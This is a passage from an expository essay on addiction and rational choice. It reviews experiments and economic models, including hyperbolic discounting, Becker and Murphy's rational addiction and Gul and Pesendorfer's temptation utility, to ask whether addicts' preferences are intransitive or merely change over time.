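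The proof deals with one menu at a time, so the cost can differ from one menu to the next. The transitive model therefore guarantees that the values behind someone's choices can be put in order, but it doesn't guarantee that their choices across several menus will be free of cycles. As with the smoker on her breaks, part of a model can be transitive even if the model gives no single ranking that predicts every choice.

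### Smokers and cigarette packets

In *Addiction and Rational Choice*, Gerstenblüth, Harris and Triunfo (2022) tested whether smokers' choices were transitive. They showed 12 pairs of cigarette packets on a screen to 97 smokers from a university in Montevideo. Each packet had one of three background colours and one of four warnings. Three warnings showed, respectively, a cadaver, a dead fetus and a mouth with a tumour. The fourth showed a boot stamping out cigarettes, with a message that smokers could quit. For each pair, the smokers clicked on the packet they considered "less risky for your health".

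Three of the pairs showed the mouth and the cadaver, the cadaver and the boot, and the boot and the mouth, with the same background colour on both packets in a pair. None of the 97 smokers chose in a cycle, whereas about a quarter would have if they had clicked at random. Another three pairs had the fetus in place of the mouth, and 91 of the 97 smokers chose consistently. The packets in one of those pairs also differed in colour, so the other six smokers may have been responding to the colour rather than choosing in a cycle.

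These results concern smokers' judgements of risk, not their preferences for smoking. No one had to choose whether or how much to smoke, or even which packet to buy. The woman with the packet of twenty could rank warnings consistently by how dangerous they make the cigarettes seem and still have cyclic preferences about how many to smoke.

The test also made it easy to avoid a cycle. The boot was the only warning that did not show death or disease, and anyone who picks it over both other warnings cannot choose in a cycle among the three. Of the 97 smokers, 89 chose the boot packet over the mouth packet both times they were offered the pair. Tversky's gambles had no such obvious winner. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it had no comparison group of non-smokers.

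One result counts slightly against the idea that addiction makes people's judgements inconsistent. The choices of 63 smokers passed every test that Gerstenblüth and colleagues applied, and these people smoked more cigarettes a day than the others. Their choices fitted a rule of comparing the warnings first and considering the colours only if the warnings were the same. Unlike Tversky's rule, this one does not ignore small differences, so it cannot produce a cycle.

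### Budgets, alcohol and hunger

Economists often look for inconsistency by giving people a budget to spend. Suppose a man has $8 to spend on fruit. When apples cost $1 and oranges $2, he buys two apples and three oranges. When apples cost $2 and oranges $1, he buys three apples and two oranges. At the first prices, his second basket would have cost only $7. He could have bought it and kept a dollar, so his choice suggests that he preferred the first basket. But at the second prices, the first basket would also have cost $7, so by the same reasoning he preferred the second.

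The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this idea to longer chains. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* sets it out as follows:

1. A basket x is directly revealed preferred to y if the person bought x when y cost the same or less.
2. It is strictly directly revealed preferred to y if y cost less.
3. It is revealed preferred to y if a chain of direct preferences leads from x to y.
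4. The person satisfies GARP if, whenever x is revealed preferred to y, y is never strictly directly revealed preferred to x.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved that someone's purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they all fit a continuous utility function in which more of any good is always better. Satisfying GARP doesn't require much thought, however. According to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, even a worm can choose food as if it were maximising a utility function.

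Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar…*, ran this test on people at a bar and measured their blood alcohol levels. People well above the legal driving limit satisfied both GARP and the independence axiom, the condition on gambles that Allais's choices violate, about as often as sober people did. In a further experiment, women took more risks at higher blood alcohol levels, while men's attitude to risk stayed the same.

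The results for women suggest that being drunk may change someone's preferences without making them inconsistent at that moment. But the drinkers chose how much to drink, so those who drank heavily may have differed from the others in other ways. Being drunk is also different from being dependent on alcohol, and most people at a bar are not alcoholics. An alcoholic's choices about the next drink may also be less consistent than the same person's choices about money.

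An experiment on hunger, which is closer to craving, gave a similar result. In *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger*, people divided tokens between two lotteries, and hunger had no significant effect on how well their choices satisfied GARP. Again, the choices were about money rather than the thing they craved.

Budget tests with only two goods also can't detect a cycle in which every pair of choices looks consistent, such as the smoker's cycle among none, one and twenty cigarettes. This is because, with two goods, a longer cycle always comes with a direct contradiction between two of the baskets, like the one in the fruit example.

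### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments offered dependent people a three-way choice between a drug, food and abstinence. An experimenter could ask smokers who have not yet smoked that day to choose between a cigarette now, a chocolate bar now, and an afternoon with neither. *The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality* shows that real offers of food are practical. In that study, women chose between combinations of milk and cookies from 11 budgets.

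Cigarettes are harder to test with, because smoking one changes how much a person wants the next. Tversky's method of payment would help, because the smoker would receive only one of her choices, drawn at random at the end, and could answer many questions before smoking anything. With 20 choices for each of the three pairs, someone who switches between rankings would be expected to choose in the direction of the cycle at most 40 times out of 60. A smoker who chose in that direction 80 per cent of the time would do so about 48 times.

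The test should also use neighbouring options that differ little in harm but noticeably in pleasure, since Tversky found the most cycles when neighbouring gambles differed little in the chance of winning but clearly in the prize. An experimenter could look for the preferences of Portmore's smoker, who always wants one more cigarette before she quits, by offering complete plans, such as quitting now, quitting after today's fifth cigarette, quitting after the sixth, and never quitting. If smokers reliably chose the later plan at each step but chose quitting now over never quitting, a cigarette they had just smoked could not explain the cycle.

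A finding of no cycles would be harder to interpret. If the woman with the packet prefers twenty cigarettes to one only after smoking the first, an experiment that collects all her answers beforehand would miss that preference. She could honestly rank twenty last and still smoke the whole packet that evening.

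## Is changing one's mind over time a failure of transitivity?

Transitivity is a condition on the preferences a person has at one time. The woman with the packet of twenty cigarettes has different preferences before and after she smokes the first one, and neither set contains a cycle.

| When | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first cigarette | one | none | twenty |
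| After it | twenty | one | none |

Her choices seemed to form a cycle because they came from both rankings. Before she smoked, she preferred one to none and none to twenty. She preferred twenty to one only afterwards, when the packet had moved from last place to first. (She can no longer choose none once she has smoked, so one against twenty is the only pair that an observer could catch her reversing.)

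*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of a dinner guest who prefers lamb to ice cream before the meal, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These choices don't make her preferences intransitive, because her state changed between one choice and the next.

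### What a reversal rules out

Attaching a time to each preference makes the difference clearer. Let x ≻ₜ y mean that a person prefers x to y at time t. Transitivity requires that if x ≻ₜ y and y ≻ₜ z, then x ≻ₜ z, with the same t in each. Constancy requires that if she prefers x to y at one time, she does so at every other time. A person can satisfy either condition without the other. Quinn's self-torturer has constant but intransitive preferences, because they form the same cycle every week. The smoker's preferences change over time, but they are transitive at each time.

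When choices made at different times form a cycle, either condition may have failed, so the smoker's evening is poor evidence of intransitive preferences.

A preference reversal over time still rules out one fixed ranking of the same options. A function u that described the smoker all evening would need u(one) > u(twenty) before the first cigarette and u(twenty) > u(one) after it. The argument from addiction therefore does not need cycles. The premise that addicts' preferences change is much easier to show, and it also implies that no fixed utility function over "none", "one" and "twenty" describes them.

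A reversal over time would support a weaker conclusion than a cycle, though. No utility function describes someone whose preferences are cyclic at a single moment. If her preferences only reverse, one function describes her before the reversal and another after it. A single function might cover both periods if it also took her state into account, as some economic models of addiction do.

### How preferences reverse as a reward gets closer

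The smoker's preferences reversed because nicotine changed her. Preferences can also reverse when nothing about the person changes except how long she has to wait. Many psychologists describe the value of a delayed reward with a formula from the psychologist James Mazur:

V = A / (1 + kD)

In this formula for hyperbolic discounting, A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and k measures how impatient the person is. The reward's value falls steeply at first, then levels off as the delay grows. If k is 1 per day, delaying an immediate reward by one day halves its value, but extending a ten-day delay to eleven days reduces the value by only a twelfth.

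Suppose a man with k = 1 per day can have 40 units of something on one day or 100 units three days later. When the smaller reward is available immediately, it is worth 40 to him and the larger one is worth 100/4 = 25, so he takes the 40. Ten days earlier, the smaller reward was worth 40/11, or about 3.6, and the larger was worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so he would have chosen to wait. The values cross one day before the smaller reward arrives, when both are worth 20.

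Exponential discounting never produces a crossing like this. Each day of delay multiplies the value by the same factor δ, so when the smaller reward is d days away, the two rewards are worth 40δᵈ and 100δᵈ⁺³. Their ratio is 0.4/δ³, which does not depend on d, so the same reward is worth more on every day. The table compares the two kinds of discounting, with δ = 0.63 so that the two agree on the day the smaller reward arrives.

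| Days until the smaller reward | Hyperbolic: 40 units | Hyperbolic: 100 units | Exponential: 40 units | Exponential: 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 14.3 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 25.2 | 15.7 |
| 0 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 25.0 |

A reinforcement-learning agent's objective is to maximise an exponentially discounted sum of rewards, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. A reward function with a constant discount factor therefore cannot describe the man in this example unless it also gives the rewards different values at different times. But his preferences are transitive on each day, because each row of the table gives every reward one value.

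A preference reversal can cost a person money, as a preference cycle can. Suppose the man holds a voucher for the 40 units. Ten days ahead, he would pay a small fee to swap it for a voucher for the 100 units, and on the day he would pay another fee to swap back. He ends up with the 40 units he started with, minus two fees. To collect more, the trader has to wait for the man's preferences to reverse again, whereas someone with a true preference cycle would keep paying fees without any wait.

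### Addiction as a temporary preference

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains addiction by reversals of this kind. Ainslie (2017) defines impulsiveness as the tendency to shift from a better, later option to a poorer, earlier one as the two get closer. On this view, a heavy drinker may really prefer at breakfast to stay sober that evening, and really prefer to drink when he passes the bar at six. He can expect this temporary preference, and expect to regret it, and still act on it.

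Other theories say that the addict isn't choosing the drug for its reward. One says that cues such as the clink of ice in a glass trigger drinking directly. Ainslie replies that this kind of learning is now known to shape what people expect, but does not control what they do. Another says that addiction is a habit that continues after the reward is gone. But addicts often have to plan and improvise to get drugs in a society that tries to stop them, which is different from mindless repetition.

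Ainslie also doubts that temporary preferences are mistakes in reasoning. People complain about their lack of willpower all the time, so they seem to know that their preferences will change. He compares the effect to an optical illusion that persists after someone has understood it. If he is right, addicts differ from Tversky's student, who attributed his cyclic choices to a mistake when he saw them.

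Hyperbolic discounting also suggests how people resist temptation. Suppose the choice between 40 and 100 units comes up every four days, and a woman with k = 1 per day treats today's decision as settling the next five as well. Taking the smaller reward all six times is worth 59.8 to her today, and waiting for the larger one all six times is worth 61.3, so she waits. She would take the 40 if she considered today's choice alone. On this account, a dieter refuses a single cake because eating it would make her expect to break the diet next time too. Grouping choices would not change the decision of someone who discounted exponentially, because the same option would be worth more in every pair.

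A plan can fail when the time comes to carry it out. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012), a paper on how people's choices change over time, opens with an example from the writer William Burroughs. He tried to give up heroin by dividing his last sixteenth of an ounce into progressively smaller shots, but did not keep to the plan.

The evidence that delay alone reverses preferences is mixed. *Discounting by Intervals* (Scholten and Read, 2006) describes an experiment in which most people preferred 100 Dutch guilders now to 110 in four weeks, but preferred 110 in 30 weeks to 100 in 26. Several other experiments did not find this reversal, or did not find it reliably. Scholten and Read think the positive results show that people give extra weight to immediate rewards, not that the discount curve keeps flattening at longer delays.

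Experiments like the one with guilders also compare choices between two different pairs of options. To observe a reversal over time, an experimenter has to ask about one pair, wait, and ask about the same pair again.

### Snacks for now and snacks for next week

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a free snack to be delivered in a week. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and nuts. A week later, the researchers came back with all the snacks and let everyone choose again. They said that they had no record of the first choice and that people could have whatever they wanted.

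Read and van Leeuwen also varied hunger. They asked some people to choose straight after lunch and others late in the afternoon, and delivered the snack at one of these two times. This gave four groups of 50.

| State when planning | State when eating | Planned an unhealthy snack | Switched from healthy to unhealthy | Switched from unhealthy to healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 82% | 5% |
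| Full | Hungry | 56% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 69% | 0% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 62% | 8% |

The last two columns give percentages of the people who had first planned that kind of snack. About 70 of the roughly 100 people who had planned to eat fruit took an unhealthy snack instead, while only about five of the others switched to fruit. If people had been choosing at random between snacks they liked equally, similar numbers would have switched each way.

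Hunger can't explain all of this. People in the bottom row had just had lunch on both occasions, and 62 per cent of those who had planned to eat fruit still changed their minds. The study used the time of day as a proxy for hunger instead of measuring it, so some people may have been hungrier on one day than the other. Read and van Leeuwen compare the people who changed their minds to smokers who promise to quit after a "last cigarette". These smokers know how strong the desire is because they feel it as they make the promise, but they ask their future selves for a restraint they will not show now.

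The simple hyperbolic formula does not explain why the ranking of the snacks reverses, because both snacks arrive at the same time. Read and van Leeuwen explain it by also counting each snack's later effects. In their illustration, the healthy snack gives 25 units of benefit in the period when the person receives it and 200 in the next, while the unhealthy one gives 100 in each period. Anything later than now counts for half. A person choosing for now values the healthy snack at 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one at 100 + 50 = 150. If both snacks are a period away, all the benefits count for half, so the healthy one is worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100. The same arithmetic applies to a cigarette, which gives its pleasure at once and does its harm later.

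The experiment found preference reversals but could not have found a cycle, because the researchers compared only two kinds of snack. It also suggests that plans have some effect on what people do. Among people who were hungry when the snack arrived and had planned to eat fruit, the same share switched to the other kind whether they had made the plan while hungry or after lunch. But more of the people who planned after lunch had chosen fruit, so more of them ended up eating it. Read and van Leeuwen noticed this pattern only after they had the results, so it would need a separate test.

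### What craving does to a choice about later

Hunger at the time of planning had a different effect. Among people who were going to be hungry when the snack arrived, 78 per cent of those who planned while hungry chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 56 per cent of those who planned after lunch. Among people who were going to be full, the figures were 44 and 26 per cent. Their hunger while planning made no difference to how much they would enjoy a snack a week later, but it changed what they ordered. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the difficulty of imagining oneself in another state.

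Addicts show the same effect with drugs. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by Badger and colleagues with 13 heroin addicts who had switched to buprenorphine, a substitute. Over eight weeks, the patients made real choices between sums of money and an extra dose of buprenorphine in five days' time, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They made some choices just before a regular dose, when they were craving it, and others just after. They valued the extra dose at a median of $60 when they were craving and $35 when they were not. Patients who were craving valued an immediate extra dose at $75.

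These figures imply a preference reversal. Offered $50 or the extra dose in five days, a patient with the median values would choose the dose if asked just before his regular medication and the money if asked just after it. The options are the same both times, and so is the state he will be in when the extra dose arrives. But with only 13 patients the medians are rough, and they do not show how many patients would reverse their choice.

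Craving changes the order of a person's preferences only if it raises the value of some things more than others. If it made a patient willing to pay twice as much for everything, his ranking would stay the same. Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* with 29 patients taking methadone, another heroin substitute. Each patient rated 40 snacks and household goods for how much he wanted them in general and how much they made him think of drugs. The researchers then picked 12 items for each patient so that the drug-related ones were not rated as more wanted in general than the others.

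The patients then bid up to $15 for these items and rated their craving, shortly after taking methadone and again about 24 hours after a dose. Each patient might have to pay for one of the items, drawn at random, so he had reason to bid what each item was worth to him at that moment. When a patient's craving was higher than usual for him, he bid more for the drug-related items but not for the others. In an earlier experiment on snack cravings, Biernacki and colleagues had found that the rise in value halved in less than an hour. If drug cravings fade as quickly, a smoker's ranking could change several times in an evening.

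These experiments support the claim that the smoker's cycle comes from a change of state, but they show that the dinner guest is too simple a comparison. She stops wanting lamb because she is full and would now benefit less from it. Badger's patients valued a future dose differently depending on how they felt when choosing, although they would be in the same condition when they took it. Their preferences may still be transitive at each moment, but a description of their behaviour has to include their state when they choose as well as their state when they take the drug.

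### Hunger and apparent irrationality in animals

Experimenters cannot tell animals what the options are, so they have to let the animals try each one many times. This training can change an animal's state before the test begins. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that differences in hunger explained some reports of irrational choice in animals, and tested this with starlings.

The starlings could choose between a larger amount of food after a longer wait and a smaller amount after a shorter wait. Both options gave half a unit of food per second of waiting. During training, the birds also had a third option, or decoy, which gave only a quarter of a unit per second. Under standard theories of rational choice, a worse third option should not affect how someone chooses between the other two. In people, a decoy often does affect this choice, and psychologists usually take this to mean that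 people judge options by comparing them with the others on offer.

There were two decoys. One gave more food than the other over a whole session, because the birds had to wait a minute between trials whatever they chose. Birds that trained with the more generous decoy were therefore less hungry. Schuck-Paim and colleagues separated the effect of hunger from the effect of the decoy in three conditions:

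- Without decoys, they gave the birds different amounts of extra food to imitate what each decoy would have provided. The birds preferred the larger, later reward more strongly when they had eaten less.
- With decoys and no control for hunger, six birds showed the same tendency, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).
- With decoys and extra food to even out what the birds had eaten, another six birds showed no detectable change (p = 0.68).

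Hunger could therefore change the starlings' preferences without a decoy, and the decoys had no detectable effect when the birds were equally hungry. Having the decoy on offer at the moment of choice also made no significant difference. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a weak effect of the decoys themselves.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger may also explain an earlier finding about grey jays. One group of jays had first chosen between one raisin and three, and another between two single raisins. Both groups then chose between one raisin a short way into a tube and three raisins further in, where the birds would feel less safe. The second group was more likely to choose the three raisins, which the original researchers took as evidence of a bias in judgement. But jays in the first group had already collected about 62 raisins each, and those in the second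 only about 25, so the second group may have taken the greater risk because they had less food stored.

These results are about the effect of adding an option, and don't test transitivity directly. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that changes of state explain every inconsistency in animals' choices. Hunger also doesn't always change what an animal prefers. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, marmosets ranked foods much the same whether or not they were hungry, but violated transitivity less often when hungry. Hunger seems to have made their choices less random.

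### Cycles among delayed rewards

A change of state or a shorter wait can explain a cycle only if the choices belong to different times. Roelofsma and Read (2000), in *Intransitive intertemporal choice*, report cycles that do not depend on either. They asked people to choose between pairs of these payments:

| Option | Amount | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 guilders | 1 week |
| B | 8 guilders | 2 weeks |
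| C | 9 guilders | 4 weeks |
| D | 10 guilders | 7 weeks |

In the most common cycle, people preferred A to B, B to C and C to D, taking the earlier payment each time, but preferred D to A. All four payments were still in the future. Receiving money between choices might have changed what people wanted, but nobody received any.

No discount curve of any shape can produce this cycle. A discount curve gives each payment one present value, which depends only on its amount and delay, and ranking payments by that value cannot create a cycle. Hyperbolic discounting can explain why someone prefers A to B today and B to A at another time, but not why they prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A today.

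Roelofsma and Read explain the cycle with a version of the rule that Tversky used to design his gambles. People take the larger payment if the amounts differ by enough, and otherwise take the earlier one. Neighbouring payments differ by only one guilder, so people ignore the difference and take the earlier one. A and D differ by three guilders, so people take the larger one and ignore the six-week wait.

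Scholten and Read propose instead that people discount by the gap between two payments, and that they discount less over a long gap than over its parts combined. Suppose a person multiplies the later payment by 0.86 if it comes one week after the earlier one, by 0.82 for two weeks, by 0.79 for three and by 0.74 for six. Then B is worth 8 × 0.86 = 6.9 against A's 7, C is worth 7.4 against B's 8, and D is worth 7.9 against C's 9, so the person chooses the earlier payment each time. But when the person compares D directly with A, D is worth 10 × 0.74 = 7.4 against A's 7, so they choose D. An ordinary discount curve cannot produce this cycle, because the factor for the whole six weeks would have to equal 0.86 × 0.82 × 0.79, or about 0.56, and D would then be worth only 5.6.

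Both explanations allow a person to have cyclic preferences at a single moment. If either is right, a different utility function for each of the person's states would not be enough to describe those preferences.

It is unclear how many people really have cyclic preferences. Scholten (2017), in *Thoughts on Analyses of Intransitive Intertemporal Preference*, acknowledges that in earlier applications of a model that allows cycles, people made each choice only once, and researchers often combined different people's choices. Either practice can produce apparent cycles when nobody has cyclic preferences. Another researcher analysed choices that individuals had made repeatedly and found that intransitive patterns were rare.

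Regenwetter, Cavagnaro and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice*, similarly found no systematic violations of transitivity in a study of 61 people and six sets of delayed payments. They compared people's choices with 20 statistical models that all assumed transitive preferences but explained the variation in choices differently. Tsai and Böckenholt, however, argue in *On the importance of distinguishing between within- and between-subject effects* that researchers should not assume that every inconsistency is an independent random error. They propose a model in which the value of an option can change systematically from one comparison to the next, as it would if people discounted by the time between payments.

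These cycles resemble those of Portmore's smoker, who always wants one more cigarette before she quits, but none of these experiments used cigarettes or other drugs.

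## Can one utility function that includes the addiction describe the behaviour?

A single utility function that includes a smoker's past smoking as an input might still describe her changing preferences. Economists call such a function state-dependent because its ranking of her options depends on her condition, so the ranking can change from hour to hour without any change in the function.

Two well-known models of addiction use a single utility function that includes the addiction. In the older one, the addict carries out a lifelong plan and never wishes she had fewer options. In the newer one, she would sometimes pay someone to take her cigarettes away. Both models can deal with preferences that change over time, but not with preferences that are cyclic at a single moment, such as those of Portmore's smoker, because they give every complete plan one number.

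### A stock of past smoking

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claim that even strong addictions usually come from looking ahead and maximising with stable preferences. In their model, a person's utility at each moment is

u(y, c, S)

where c is how much of the addictive good she consumes now, y is how much she consumes of everything else, and S is her stock of past consumption. The stock changes at the rate

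dS/dt = c − δS.

Smoking adds to the stock, and a fraction δ of it wears off in each unit of time. If a man has a stock of 100 and a tenth of it wears off each day, ten cigarettes a day will keep it constant. At fifteen a day it climbs towards 150, and if he stops smoking it falls to about 37 in ten days. (The full equation has another term for money he spends on making the stock fall faster.)

The person plans her consumption for the rest of her life to maximise her discounted utility, within what she can afford. She discounts exponentially, so she doesn't abandon the plan merely because time has passed.

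The stock of past consumption has two effects on someone with a harmful addiction. One is tolerance, which means that the more a person has smoked, the less utility they get from a given amount of smoking now. The other is that past smoking raises the gain from smoking more now. These effects are compatible because a heavy smoker may enjoy a day of smoking less than a beginner does, but suffer so much on a day without cigarettes that smoking makes a bigger difference to them than it does to the beginner.

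A higher gain from smoking now is not enough to make a planner smoke more, because she also considers the harm to come. In a simplified version of the model, Becker and Murphy show that past use increases present use only if

(ρ + 2δ) α_cS > −α_SS.

Here ρ is the rate at which she discounts the future, α_cS measures how much a larger stock raises the gain from present use, and −α_SS measures how quickly the harm from each addition to the stock grows. The left side is larger for people who care less about the future and for goods whose effects wear off faster. Cigarettes can therefore be addictive for an impatient person but not for a patient one.

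### How a planner becomes addicted

Someone with fixed preferences can become and stay addicted. Suppose, for example, that a woman decides each year whether to smoke, and her stock depends only on whether she smoked the year before. Her utility for the year is as follows:

| | Smokes this year | Does not smoke this year |
|---|---|---|
| Did not smoke last year | 5 | 0 |
| Smoked last year | −1 | −12 |

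She develops tolerance, so the value of a year of smoking falls from 5 at first to −1 later. But the advantage of smoking over abstaining rises from 5 to 11, because once she is a smoker, a year without cigarettes means withdrawal and is worth −12.

Suppose she multiplies each further year's utility by 0.9. If she never smokes, her total is 0. If she starts and carries on, she gets 5 this year and −1 in every later year, for a total of 5 − 9 = −4. Starting and then quitting is worse, at 5 − 10.8 = −5.8, so she doesn't start.

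Now suppose she goes through a divorce. For that one year, smoking is worth 3 and not smoking is worth −7. Starting to smoke gives her 3 − 9 = −6, which is better than −7, so she starts. The next year, the numbers in the table apply again, but she is now in the second row. Quitting would give her −12 and then 0 a year. Smoking for good gives her −1 a year, for a total of −10, so she keeps smoking. She faces the same choice every later year and never quits.

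The table and the discount factor give a single function that describes her throughout, although she preferred not smoking before the divorce and smoking after it. Becker and Murphy make the same point about soldiers who became addicted under the stress of the Vietnam War. Most gave up drugs when they came home, but many did not. The woman's case also illustrates their answer to critics who object that real addicts are unhappy. She is unhappy as a smoker (−10), but she would be unhappier if someone forced her to quit (−12).

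When people can choose how much to smoke, the model can produce a threshold stock, below which a person's consumption falls to nothing and above which it rises to a high level. Becker and Murphy think this explains why few people smoke only a little. If the addiction is strong enough, the model also explains why people quit all at once. Someone who plans to smoke very little next month has less reason to keep her stock up by smoking this month, so a decision to quit makes cigarettes less attractive immediately.

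"A Theory of Rational Addiction" explains binge eating with two stocks that build up as a person eats. One, called eating capital, makes eating more attractive and wears off quickly. The other is weight, which makes eating less attractive and falls slowly. When a man with low weight starts to overeat, his eating capital grows faster than his weight. Eventually his weight catches up and he eats less. His eating capital then runs down, which keeps his appetite low even after he starts losing weight. Once he is thin enough, he starts overeating again. In this model he follows one plan throughout, although an observer who sees him switch between diets and binges might conclude that his preferences form a cycle.

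### Do future prices affect present smoking?

Becker and Murphy's smoker responds to today's price, her existing habit and the prices she expects. A smoker who ignored the future would respond only to the first two. Suppose that, during her divorce, the woman in the example learns that a permanent tax on cigarettes will start next year and reduce her utility by 0.3 units in every year she smokes. If she started now, quitting next year (−12) would be better than continuing to smoke (−13). Starting now is therefore worth 3 − 10.8 = −7.8, which is less than the −7 from not smoking, so she doesn't start, even though the news hasn't changed today's price.

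Economists have tested this prediction many times. The usual method is to explain each year's consumption by the current price and by consumption in the years before and after:

cₜ = a₀ + a₁cₜ₋₁ + a₂pₜ + a₃cₜ₊₁.

A positive a₁ suggests that past use raises present use, and a positive a₃ suggests that people look ahead. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy used a test like this in 1994 and found that people bought fewer cigarettes when future prices were higher.

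Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the same method to foods that nobody considers addictive, and found that milk, eggs and oranges also seemed rationally addictive. In their Canadian data, milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes. The method tends to go wrong when consumption changes slowly. If a country drinks 100 litres of milk per person one year, 98 the next and 96 the year after, the first and third figures predict the second very well, whether or not anyone plans ahead. Auld and Grootendorst concluded that researchers often can't use figures of this kind to distinguish rational addiction from slow change.

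In *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, Dragone and Raggi (2020) attribute the paradox to the equation rather than the theory. They replaced next year's consumption with next year's price and reanalysed the same Canadian data.

| Good | Estimated effect of next year's price | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.136 | 0.120 |

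Only the estimate for cigarettes is statistically significant, so milk no longer appears addictive. But the estimate for milk is larger than the one for cigarettes, and is not significant because it is so imprecise. Dragone and Raggi also ran simulations in which their method did not misclassify slow change as addiction, but each simulated series had 500 periods, while the Canadian data have one figure a year, starting in the 1960s.

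Even a clear result would show only that smokers look ahead. Dragone and Raggi acknowledge that a model with hyperbolic discounting makes the same prediction about future taxes as Becker and Murphy's model, and that no sharp test can distinguish the two. People also respond to information about distant harm. Becker and Murphy report that cigarette consumption per person in the United States was 34 per cent lower 11 years after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964. This is good evidence against the view that most smokers ignore the future, but a smoker can care about getting cancer at 60 without having a lifelong plan for smoking.

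These tests also assume that the utility function has a particular mathematical form. In 2010, the economist Ian Crawford published a revealed-preference test that avoids this assumption. Like GARP, it checks whether any function could fit a person's purchases, but it allows utility to depend on past consumption. A failure would therefore count against a whole class of functions, while a pass would show less because the test allows so many functions.

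### What a planner would never do

Becker and Murphy's model does not fit the woman with the packet of twenty, who preferred one cigarette to twenty only until she had smoked the first. The model's smoker plans ahead, and her utility function gives each whole evening one number that already accounts for how the first cigarette will affect her. If she ranked one above twenty beforehand, she would still do so after the first cigarette and would stop there, unless she had learned something new from it.

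A planner would also never pay just to have fewer options. If she wants an evening without cigarettes, she can have one even with a packet in the house. But smokers try to put cigarettes out of their own reach. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes a man who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal, swearing never again to risk orphaning his children, and three hours later is out looking for an open shop.

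Becker and Murphy explain failed attempts to quit as a search for a less painful method. A rational addict may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, until he finds one. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. They think both will act once the long-term benefit sufficiently exceeds the short-term loss. This may explain why someone quits on the fifth attempt, but not why Schelling's smoker destroyed cigarettes that he could have left alone.

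Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Harmful Addiction*, add that an observer can't tell from a person's choices whether her addiction is harmful in Becker and Murphy's sense, because that depends on when she gets her utility. Suppose a cigarette gives a woman 10 units of utility now and takes away 5 next year, which she discounts to 4.5. She will make the same choices as someone who gets 5.5 units now and suffers no harm later.

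### Paying to remove a temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer keep a single function but apply it to sets of options. Having cigarettes in the house and not smoking them can then have a different value from having no cigarettes in the house. In their model, a person chooses an amount d of a drug and an amount c of other goods from the set B of combinations she can afford. If she consumed d₋₁ of the drug in the previous period, the value of her situation is

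W(d₋₁) = max [u(c, d) + σ(d₋₁)v(d) + γW(d)] − max σ(d₋₁)v(d̂).

She takes both maxima over everything in B. The equation has three main parts:

- u(c, d) + γW(d) is the commitment utility, which includes her discounted future. It ranks the options as she would if she could bind herself to one of them in advance.
- v(d) is the temptation utility, and σ(d₋₁) is the strength of temptation. If the drug is addictive, σ increases with past use.
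- The last term subtracts the temptation utility of the most tempting option available (d̂), whether or not she chooses it.

If she takes the most tempting option, the two temptation terms cancel out. If she resists it, she pays a cost for self-control.

Suppose a woman can either smoke this evening or not. Her commitment utility is 10 for not smoking and 4 for smoking, and her temptation utility v is 0 for not smoking and 1 for smoking. If someone has removed the cigarettes, nothing tempts her and her overall utility is 10. If the cigarettes are in reach, her overall utility is 10 − σ when she resists and 4 + σ − σ = 4 when she smokes.

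| Strength of temptation σ | Cigarettes removed | In reach, resists | In reach, smokes | What she does | Most she would pay to remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 | resists | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 | resists | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 | smokes | 6 |

With an ordinary utility function over consumption, a set of options is worth as much as its best option. The evening would then still be worth 10 with cigarettes in reach, and she would never sacrifice anything to remove them. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a light smoker with σ = 3 would sacrifice up to 3 units to remove cigarettes she wasn't going to smoke, because resisting them is unpleasant. A heavy smoker with σ = 8 would sacrifice up to 6, because she would otherwise smoke them.

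The same function can describe the woman with the packet of twenty. Suppose her commitment utility is 10 for one cigarette, 8 for none and 4 for twenty, which is a consistent ranking. Once she has smoked the first cigarette, twenty tempts her and σ rises to 8. Stopping at one is then worth 10 − 8 = 2, so she prefers to finish the packet, which is worth 4. If she foresees this, she will let her flatmate hide the packet and settle for an evening without cigarettes, worth 8. If no one hides it, she may still open it because resisting would be too hard.

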